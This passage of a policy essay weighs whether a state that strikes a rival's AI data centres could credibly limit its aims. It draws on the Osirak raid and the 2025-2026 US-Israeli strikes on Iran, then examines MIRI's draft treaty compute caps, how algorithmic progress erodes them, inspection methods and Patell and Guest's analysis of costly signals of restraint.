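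The raid also led to the "Begin Doctrine", named after Israel's prime minister. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* describes it as a commitment not to let an avowed enemy develop nuclear weapons. Such a warning may deter a state from rebuilding, but a state that rebuilds anyway will want to do so secretly. If a target hid its new AI clusters for the same reason, the attacker would find it harder to tell when it had gained enough time, and might attack on weaker evidence.

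### Iran from the June 2025 strikes to war

Iran is closer to the case of a strike with declared limits. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. That morning the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told reporters that the operation had not targeted Iranian troops or civilians, was not about regime change and was "most certainly not open ended", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). He also said that its scope "was intentionally limited" and that the United States had told Iran precisely what it could do to have peace.

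Hegseth's stated aim, though, was to destroy or severely degrade the nuclear programme, which goes well beyond gaining time. The president also coupled his assurances with a threat, telling Iran to expect either peace or a far greater tragedy than it had already suffered (Arab News, *Transcript of Trump’s speech on US attack on Iranian nuclear sites*, 2025).

The attacks also made it much harder to find out whether Iran was rebuilding. On 12 June, Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By the end of the month, the agency decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

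IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency by law on 2 July 2025. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* records that 19 of the board's 35 members voted for it. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that past attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

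American officials had been confident about the damage. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that Iran would have to rebuild all three sites entirely, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025). But inspectors could not check the bombed sites. In satellite pictures they saw regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, which could have meant rebuilding, salvage or something else. On 27 February 2026 the UN nuclear agency reported that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Iran had let inspectors into nearly all the undamaged sites, but those visits could not establish whether enrichment had stopped.

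The United States and Israel attacked again the next day. Trump said in the address published by the Miller Center that Iran had "attempted to rebuild" its nuclear programme. He also told Iranians to "take over your government" (Associated Press, *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’*, 2026). At a briefing on 2 March, Hegseth said that after the 2025 strikes Washington had warned Iran, "Rebuild it and we'll stop you again, this time, far worse" (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*).

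This time the aims included destroying Iran's missiles, its missile production and its navy. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, whereas in June 2025 they had used about 75 precision-guided weapons. Hegseth denied that the campaign was a "so-called regime-change war", but added that "the regime sure did change".

The limits that Hegseth announced in 2025 fairly described that operation, but they did not bind the United States eight months later. The United States didn't exactly break a promise, since by Hegseth's account it had said it would return if Iran rebuilt. But a government that hears similar assurances after losing its data centres will probably remember how the Iranian case ended.

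Rebuilding alone does not explain the war. American officials also cited Iran's missiles, its threats to shipping and decades of violence against Americans, and the IAEA never confirmed that Iran was rebuilding. But once the inspectors had lost access, nobody could show that Iran had stopped, and the United States went to war without waiting for proof that it hadn't.

The second attack did not settle the matter either, and anyone deciding whether to strike a third time would know less about Iran's programme than they did before the first attack. Before the first strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. In June 2026 the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. By November it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, which it still hadn't located. *West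 presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling".

This is a problem for MIRI's treaty, under which an attack ends once inspectors certify that the forbidden activity has stopped. The attack may drive the inspectors out, and the target may see little reason to let them back in while it expects more bombs.

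### Where the comparison with AI fails

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives this as one reason to doubt that states would fight preventive wars over AI. Striking a nuclear-armed country a second time could be too dangerous to attempt, so the cycle of strikes and rebuilding might stop early, but it might also end in a nuclear war.

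The target of a strike on AI clusters would have more reason than Iran did to suspect that the delay was part of a race. The United States and Israel were not racing Iran to build a first bomb. The United States had already had nuclear weapons for 80 years, and delaying Iran did not bring the United States closer to a new technology it could use to dominate everyone else.

A large AI cluster is harder to hide than Iran's uranium, so an attacker could see an AI programme recovering more clearly than inspectors could see Iran's, at least while training still needs large sites. The attacker might also have to decide about a second strike much sooner, because the replacement cluster will probably use better chips and algorithms, whereas stored uranium doesn't improve.

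Iran was legally required to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors, and the Security Council had told it to stop enriching uranium. No comparable rules govern which AI clusters states may build. After a strike, a new data centre could start another attempt at superintelligence or replace the computers that ran the country's hospitals, and the attacker and the target would have no agreed way to tell which it was.

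## Could a cap on training compute be a believable end state?

An attacker that promises to stop has to declare the condition at which it will do so, called the end state. The target has little reason to believe in the end state unless it meets four requirements. The attacker must define the condition before it attacks, because otherwise it could change the condition later to suit itself. Both governments must be able to observe whether the target has met the condition. The target must be able to meet it with smaller losses than it would suffer by fighting on. Once the target has met it, the attacker must be obliged to stop.

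"China must train no model with more than 10^24 FLOP" is much better, at least as a definition, than "China must no longer threaten us with AI", which would fail on every count. The number means the same thing in English and Chinese, unlike "AGI" or "super intelligence", and developers can calculate whether a training run will exceed the limit before they start it.

### How to count training compute

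A language model consists of parameters, another name for its weights, and learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to calculate the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The standard formula, which Rahman (2026) uses in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is therefore

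training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text, this gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

A model a tenth of the size could train on ten times as much text for the same total. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

Inspectors could check a developer's figure for training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. If each chip ran at a practical speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

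### The limits in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues build their draft treaty around these limits:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer submits code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
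| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring |

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limits on training. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second and take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit format that doubles the speed. The owner of an unregistered cluster of this size could therefore pass 10^22 FLOP within three weeks but would need about two to five years to reach 10^24.

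Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP because they thought that models trained with that much compute were not yet dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted some margin for later improvements.

### How far the cap is below today's training runs

Existing laws set higher thresholds and don't ban training above them. Under *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then carry out safety evaluations. According to Rahman, California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 used the same figure. Both deal mainly with disclosure.

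The largest known training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times MIRI's cap. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates that the largest 2026 models took about 1.3 × 10^27, and that runs could reach 2 × 10^28 by 2028. Large runs are also becoming common. Epoch AI recorded the first model above 10^26 in February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

A government could obey the cap within a day by ordering its companies to stop their large training runs. It could keep using its existing models, and Scher and colleagues allow exemptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But it would have to stop training frontier models. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much compute as the cap allows.

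States have accepted limits below their current strength before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. But that treaty limited all of them, and a target would find a compute cap much harder to accept if the attacker were not bound by it.

### How a fixed cap loses its force

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful today as it was then, but each year 10^24 FLOP of training produces a better model.

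Better algorithms and data are the main reason a fixed cap on training compute may not stop AI progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) gives the highest estimate, which implies a halving every two months.

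The table shows what each rate would do to a cap of 10^24 FLOP if it continued.

| Yearly gain | Total gain after three years | Cap that would then allow only today's 10^24-FLOP capability | Time until a 10^24-FLOP run matches today's largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10^22 | 5.7 years |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10^21 | 2.7 years |
| 60× | 216,000× | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 years |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, since a single H100 could perform 4.6 × 10^18 operations in about three hours. Ho also has doubts about the tenfold rate. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though their designs are not very different.

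A few methods that help most in large runs may be part of the explanation. In one study that Ho discusses, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

If most progress comes from such methods, a cap would slow some of the progress that would otherwise weaken it, because developers couldn't test or use methods that help only above the cap. But a run of 10^24 FLOP is already large enough to benefit from most of the methods found so far, and the study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so nobody knows whether the trend holds at larger scales. A single invention can also weaken the cap without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute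 required by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate.

Developers can also distill existing models, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3% as much compute to train. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A state that obeyed the cap could therefore still use the results of much larger training runs.

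Improving an existing model directly takes even less compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1% is 10^23, which is MIRI's limit. For a model trained with as much compute as the largest known run, 1% is 5 × 10^24, fifty times the limit. The ban on further training would therefore restrict upgrades to the biggest models much more than upgrades to mid-sized ones.

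Reinforcement learning has made this later training more important. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says the resulting gain is about as large as the gain from the Transformer architecture, at least on some benchmarks. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. Extra compute can also bring less improvement than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4, the largest known run, markedly better than smaller rivals.

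A model can also do better if it spends longer on each problem or tries many answers, which uses compute after training. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once takes only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. No existing legal threshold counts this later compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a better measure of capability. A treaty based on that sum would be much more intrusive, because inspectors would have to monitor how people used finished models as well as how companies made new ones. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is a little more hopeful, since dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

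Rahman finds that advances in distributed training, in which separate sites train one model together, weaken the 16-H100 limit. Barnett suggests that states could respond by capping the memory of unregistered clusters or lowering the limit on their size.

### When the attacker has to ask for more

Suppose the United States bombs China's largest clusters in 2027 and declares that it will stop once China keeps every training run below 10^24 FLOP. China complies. Training becomes three times as efficient each year, so by 2030 a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027. American officials now want a cap of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. They also want to reduce the limit on unregistered clusters by the same factor, from 16 H100s to 0.6, which would require China to register every H100.

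The Americans may be sincere in asking for a lower limit, because the original one no longer prevents what they feared. But a state that wanted to keep China weak would ask for the same thing. Chinese officials met the first condition and now face a harsher one, like Schelling's opponent who retreats a mile and is told to retreat another. A much lower limit would also bring inspectors into ordinary research and small businesses, since MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

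Scher and colleagues give the treaty's technical body the power to change thresholds. In an emergency its director-general can lower a cap at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. On paper, this protects China against a series of new demands. But China could also keep the cap at a level that Washington no longer considers safe, and Washington might then strike again despite the treaty. A cap obliges an attacker to stop only through a rule like Article XII's, which requires the attack to end once inspectors certify compliance. That rule does little to restrain an attacker that rejects the cap the inspectors are applying.

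Barnett recommends caution, because governments may lose the ability to restrain AI without anyone knowing. This is sensible advice for avoiding a catastrophe, but a cautious attacker will ask for a lower cap before it can prove that one is necessary, and the target will find that suspicious.

An attacker could reduce the suspicion by announcing a schedule at the start, for instance that the cap will fall threefold every year for three years. China would then know in advance how far the cap was due to fall, and could see whether Washington later demanded deeper cuts. But the schedule could be wrong. If progress were tenfold a year, the cap would be 37 times too high after three years. If Washington kept to the schedule anyway, it would give China unusually good evidence that its aims were limited, but it would also be accepting the danger it had gone to war to avoid.

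The other way to keep the cap fixed is to slow research that reduces the compute AI needs. Barnett thinks states would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and MIRI's treaty includes a ban on methods that would dramatically reduce the compute needed for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But unlike a limit on chips, a limit on research would require Chinese scientists to explain their work to inspectors, including some from the country that had just bombed China.

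The EU's experience suggests that governments would struggle to agree even on whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to make life easier for their own companies. The law requires the European Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes, but in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The EU revised other parts of the AI Act in May 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* still gives the threshold as 10^25. If friendly governments find it this hard to change a reporting threshold, two that have recently fought are unlikely to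 find it easier to tighten a ban.

### What inspectors could check

Outsiders can already find the largest data centres. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits, and it has estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site from outside. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate clusters of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

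But the size of a building doesn't show how many FLOP a training run inside it used. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from the model's test scores, and labels the figure low-precision in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. An attacker would want better evidence before it agreed to stop. Since 100,000 H100s can pass MIRI's cap in seven hours, an inspector who visited a site with that many chips once a month could easily miss a violation.

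Registers would help track the chips themselves. Under the draft, states would list every large cluster by location and serial number, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision. New chips are the easiest to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Existing chips are harder to track. Barnett points out that smugglers leave few records, that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that armed forces may refuse to let foreigners into their data centres.

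Inspectors would have to stay on site or leave equipment there to check what registered chips are doing. The IAEA monitors nuclear material this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, which shows that states can tolerate permanent monitoring. But no treaty has yet required inspectors to find out what software is running on a rival's chips.

Measurements of power, heat and network traffic would give some clues to how chips are being used. Scher and colleagues don't think these would be enough alone, and want to combine them with cameras, inspectors and reruns of the work that operators have declared. They also suggest connecting chips with slow cables, so that a site could serve customers but could not train large models with 2025 algorithms. Inspectors can see the cables, but this method will become less reliable as developers learn to train with slower connections.

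Monitoring equipment inside the chips might eventually allow remote checks. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues expected that versions able to withstand a determined state would take another two to five years, though less secure ones might be ready within months. They warned that owners could probably bypass the security on current chips. A government planning a strike in 2027 therefore couldn't rely on chips that report their own use, and would have to offer the target on-site inspections instead.

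The crudest check, cutting power to the chips, is also the most dependable, because nobody can train on unpowered chips and inspectors can see that the power is off. The target would lose all the economic benefit of those chips, so it would probably accept this at a few training sites at most.

All of these methods require the target to cooperate soon after an attack, but Iran withdrew cooperation after it was attacked. The target also has a practical reason to refuse, because the attacker could use a register of its clusters to choose where to bomb. Scher and colleagues say that one advantage of consolidating chips is that they become easier to watch and disable. A government that had just lost its main data centres would have to gather most of its remaining chips at known addresses and give those addresses to the attacker. Neutral inspectors could keep some details confidential, but they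 could hardly hide the location of a large data centre.

Inspectors also can't do much about models the target has already made. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a state could never prove that it had deleted every copy. If the target already had a model that could automate AI research, it could comply fully with a cap on training and still make rapid progress. The attacker would then have a strong reason not to stop, so a cap is believable only if the attack comes before such a model exists.

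### Other end states

A ban on fully automated AI research, which MAIM's proponents prefer, would target the danger more directly than a cap on training compute. But it is open to Abecassis's objection that automation arrives by degrees. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026. A rise like that has no clear point at which a government could say that research had become fully automated.

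The ban would also be hard to verify, so a target could comply within minutes and be unable to prove it. Inspectors would have to distinguish a model improving its successor from one writing software for a bank, when both use the same chips and often the same programming language. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

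Limits on hardware are easier to check. An attacker could demand that the target keep no more than a certain number of AI chips, and inspectors could count them. But hospitals and banks use the same chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a state that destroys its chips and dismantles its chip factories may need a decade or more to recover. A target would find it hard to believe that anyone who demanded this wanted only a couple of years' delay. Sealing the training clusters and leaving them switched off would be better, since the target would still own the chips and could restart them later. But that would also make the attacker worry that the target might restart them overnight.

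A fixed delay suits an attacker that says it only wants time. Under a rule such as "No training run above 10^24 FLOP until 1 January 2029", the target knows exactly when its obligation ends. By contrast, Scher and colleagues want MIRI's treaty to impose a halt that could last decades, until researchers have a years-long record of success in making AI safe and governments have dealt with other dangers. They think five years might not be enough. They may be right about the risk, but a target would see little difference between a delay of unknown length and a permanent one.

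A short period also makes erosion easier to tolerate. With threefold yearly progress, a run at the cap after two years would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, far below the current frontier. With tenfold progress, it would match one of 10^26, only a fifth of the largest known run. The cap would fail before the two years were over only with something like sixtyfold progress. The attacker could therefore promise not to lower the cap during the period without the target's consent, and on most estimates it could safely keep that promise.

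The difficulty comes when the cap is due to end. If the attacker has not finished whatever it needed the time for, it will want an extension, and the target will be about to resume large training runs with algorithms that have improved for two years. The target cannot know in advance what the attacker will do then, but on 2 January 2029 it will know whether the attacker kept its word. It could never learn that from a cap that has no end date and keeps falling.

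## Would the striking state limit its own AI development?

A target that accepts a two-year cap on its training runs will watch what the attacker trains in the meantime. If American companies keep building larger models while China obeys the cap, the promise to lift it in 2029 is worth much less, because by then China may be too far behind to catch up.

Delaney expects that a state that fears superintelligence enough to attack a rival's project would also be willing to limit its own in exchange for a slowdown. If the attacker refuses, the target has reason to doubt that the attacker feared the technology. The attacker may still have sincerely feared its rival, but from the outside it would look much like a government seeking dominance.

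In the running example, the target put the chance that the attacker sought dominance at 36% after the first strike. Suppose an attacker seeking dominance would halt its own frontier training with probability 0.2, and one seeking only delay would do so with probability 0.7. The estimate then falls to 14% if the attacker halts and rises to 60% if it continues. But a halt is this informative only if an attacker seeking dominance would be very reluctant to halt, which depends on the terms of the halt.

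### Equal limits after an unequal attack

The simplest offer is an equal freeze, in which neither state trains frontier models until the target has rebuilt. A freeze preserves whatever lead exists when it begins, so it is less neutral than it sounds. The table assumes a four-month American lead and a strike that sets the target back two years, and it shows the attacker's position at the end of those two years.

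| What the attacker does while the target rebuilds | If the leader struck | If the runner-up struck |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps working | 28 months ahead | 20 months ahead |
| Works for a year, then stops | 16 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
| Stops at once | 4 months ahead | 4 months behind |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, since governments that have just fought may need a year to reach an agreement. An attacker that stops AI development only when the talks succeed keeps the lead it gained during them. Even an attacker that stops at once can spend two years using its existing models in its industry and armed forces, while the target has few chips left to do the same.

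Equal compute ceilings would let both states keep training, up to the same limit. But if the limit is 10^25 FLOP per run and the target's surviving chips can manage only 10^24, the attacker could train with ten times as much compute under the same rule. A limit of 10^24 would remove that advantage, though the attacker could still carry out many more runs and experiments, so a ceiling on each country's total research compute would be fairer than one on single runs. The state with better algorithms would stay ahead at first, but ideas spread more easily than chips, so the target would have some chance of narrowing the gap, which it would not have under a complete freeze.

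The leader could undo the strike's effect on the race only by pausing until the other side caught up. If the United States had struck, it would have to pause for 24 months to restore the original gap, or for 28 months to let China draw level. If China had struck, it could keep working for four months, until it drew level with the United States, and would then have to pause for the remaining 20.

An attacker that wanted a lead would lose it by waiting for the target to catch up, while one that wanted two years to prepare defences against engineered diseases might lose little, since it could do much of that work with existing models. An offer to wait is therefore the most convincing one, but also the hardest to make. The target would have reason to hide its progress to prolong the wait, and a government that struck because it distrusted its rival would have to let that rival catch up just after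 giving it a grievance. Probably only an attacker that feared the technology itself could accept such terms.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States should resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. An attacker that struck first and offered to limit itself later would reverse this order.

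### A promise not to use dominance

Any freeze may end, and the target would then have to rely on the attacker's promises. Patell and Guest study such promises, asking how the United States could build very powerful AI and still convince its rivals that it would not use the technology to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They write about restraint in general, by a country that hasn't attacked anyone, and leave freezes and balances of power to others.

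Their appendices set out a game between two states, here the United States and China. The United States may be restrained or aggressive, and only its own government knows which. The United States makes a promise, and China then decides whether to start a preventive war. If China waits, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Some invented numbers show how the game works. War would cost each side 30. Dominance would bring an aggressive United States a gain of 100 and cost China 330, while a restrained United States would gain nothing from it. If breaking the promise would cost 20 in lost reputation, an aggressive government would break it and come out 80 ahead. China should therefore ignore the promise if it thinks it faces such a government, because a war that costs 30 is better than domination. If breaking the promise would cost 120, even an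 aggressive government would keep its word. In general, the promise holds only if

*V* ≤ *m*,

where *V* is the gain from dominance and *m* is the cost of breaking the promise.

When *m* is large enough, both restrained and aggressive governments make the promise. China therefore doesn't learn which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know, because neither kind will attack.

Patell and Guest find that a promise can also reveal a government's type, but only if an aggressive government would rather fight now than leave its future advantage unused. It might prefer war if it expects China to build an equally powerful AI later. Suppose it would lose 40 by leaving the advantage unused, 150 by breaking the promise, and 30 by fighting now. If it promised, it would lose at least 40, so it would refuse, and the refusal would warn China.

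### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's division of costly signals into four kinds, based on when a state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on its later behaviour.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does it make the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain from dominance |
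| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Yes, on the same condition as tying hands |

Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive government would pay more than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war. In the example, a restrained government would pay up to 30, because that is what it would lose in the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 100 from dominance. It would therefore copy any payment that a restrained government was willing to make. For the same reason, an attacker could not show restraint by paying cash for the data centres it had destroyed, since a state planning to dominate its victim would pay too. Spreading the payments over several years would turn them into instalment costs,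 with the same result.

Tying hands usually means making a public promise that leaders would be embarrassed to break. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a state for broken promises in their later dealings with it, but a dominant state might no longer care. Ruling as a tyrant has disadvantages compared with simply growing richer than everyone else, so the state would still have some reason to keep its promise, but probably not enough on its own.

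Reducible costs look better because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. But powerful AI may make its owner so rich that a sum that matters today would be trivial by the time the promise was tested. Patell and Guest call the general form of this difficulty the power shift problem.

### Governments that change their minds

Their second difficulty is the type shift problem. A restrained government may lose an election, or come to like the idea of dominance as it gets closer. If *p* is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive and breaks its promise, the target should hold back from war only if

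*p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>,

where *c* is what war would cost the target and *V*<sub>B</sub> is what domination would cost it. With the numbers above, the limit is 30/330, or about 9%, the same as the earlier cut-off for escalating.

Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that the attacker's government turns aggressive. The total reaches 8.7% after three years and 11.5% after four, so the target could accept a three-year promise but not a four-year one. That is another advantage of a short delay. (The formula assumes that the new government would break the promise. If the penalty were large enough to restrain even an aggressive government, a change of mind would do no harm.)

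Both problems are worst when the target is certain that the attacker will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real governments will doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it and whether the United States would want to dominate them. These doubts make restraint much easier to demonstrate, since small measures may be enough to keep a rival from fighting.

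The target that sees a 36% chance that its rival seeks dominance may also think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 50% chance that the rival would reach it. The overall danger is then 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 9%. That is right at the cut-off, so even a weak reassurance could persuade the target to wait.

### How the United States might bind itself

Patell and Guest suggest combining many measures, since none would be enough alone. Diplomacy requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of a government's aims. But regular contact gives rivals fresh evidence, which helps if those aims might change.

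Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. The United States has already accepted the principle in the UN Charter. A government could remove the rule later, so Patell and Guest want public procedures for changing it, audits if anyone changes it, and tight limits on access to models that lack the rule.

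Institutional changes could make a surprise attack harder to order. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could insist on fuller reports about secret weapons programmes that use AI. Congress could also require consultation before the use of force, but the law would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons or a delaying strike that was over in a night might fall outside that definition. The rules on covert action also have gaps, because a president can sometimes keep the full intelligence committees uninformed indefinitely.

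The strongest measures are what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling impossible. The United States might build AI that could not design decisive weapons, or that always refused to. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would have to check every model they knew about and rule out secret ones, which would take even more intrusive inspection than a cap on training would. An AI that only did ordinary science could still make discoveries with military uses, or help build a successor without the safeguard. Delaney suggests instructing models to block any such successor, but doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits.

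Patell and Guest also describe three speculative mechanisms. One is escrow, in which a neutral party would hold something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. Money is a poor choice because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Chips might work better because they could stay in another country indefinitely while American companies used them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Losing the chips would still have to outweigh the gains from dominance, and a dominant United States might take them back by force.

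Active shields are weapons that work only in defence, such as missiles that disable themselves if they enter a rival's airspace. They would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and neither side could trick them about where they were or who had attacked first.

Automatic degradation would lock or destroy some of a country's own key assets if that country struck first. A simple version is a switch that cuts power to important military data centres. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would similarly return automatically after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic penalty is hard to evade, but a rival might trigger it by faking evidence of a first strike.

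Patell and Guest admit that these last three ideas are far outside normal policy and that the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. They answer the objection that restraint benefits adversaries by pointing out that it would help the United States avoid a terrible war. They also note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory during the Cold War.

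### What changes once the state has attacked

Like Mazarr's pledge not to strike, most of these measures assume that nobody has attacked yet. Patell and Guest point out that a reputation for restraint makes promises easier to believe, but a state that has just bombed its rival's data centres starts with a worse reputation. Voters who approved of the strike are also unlikely to punish their leaders for another one.

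Constitutional limits may look weaker as well. The Trump administration said it didn't need congressional approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran, although some members of Congress disagreed. If a president destroyed Chinese data centres on the same basis, Chinese officials would have little reason to expect Congress to prevent the next attack.

The strike also reduces some of the helpful uncertainty. Suppose the target now thinks there is an 80% chance, up from 50%, that the attacker will reach a decisive advantage if one is possible. With its other estimates unchanged, the overall danger rises from 9% to about 14%. If the attacker then continues its own training, and the target's estimate that it seeks dominance rises to 60% as in the earlier calculation, the danger is 24%. If the attacker halts its training, the danger is less than 6%, and the halt should also make the target less sure that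 the attacker will reach a decisive advantage first. In this example, the target should escalate if the attacker continues its own programme and wait if the attacker stops.

The attacker still has to show that it won't resume AI development. It could put its own clusters under the same inspections as the target's, or place a large share of its chips in a country that both sides trust. Patell and Guest leave open whether agreements between several countries would allow stronger mechanisms than one country can create alone. A joint freeze might be an example, because each side could resume if the other did. But the attacker would still have working clusters after destroying the target's, so the target's threat to resume would restrain the attacker very little until the target had rebuilt.

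A state could avoid some of this by binding itself before the strike. It could adapt automatic degradation so that an attack on a rival's clusters also shut down its own for the same length of time. The attack would still delay AI progress, but a state seeking a lead would gain much less from it. But the arrangement would itself alarm the rival by showing that the government was considering a strike. Patell and Guest similarly worry that some of their own proposals could suggest that powerful new AI weapons were on the way.

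### Pauses by companies

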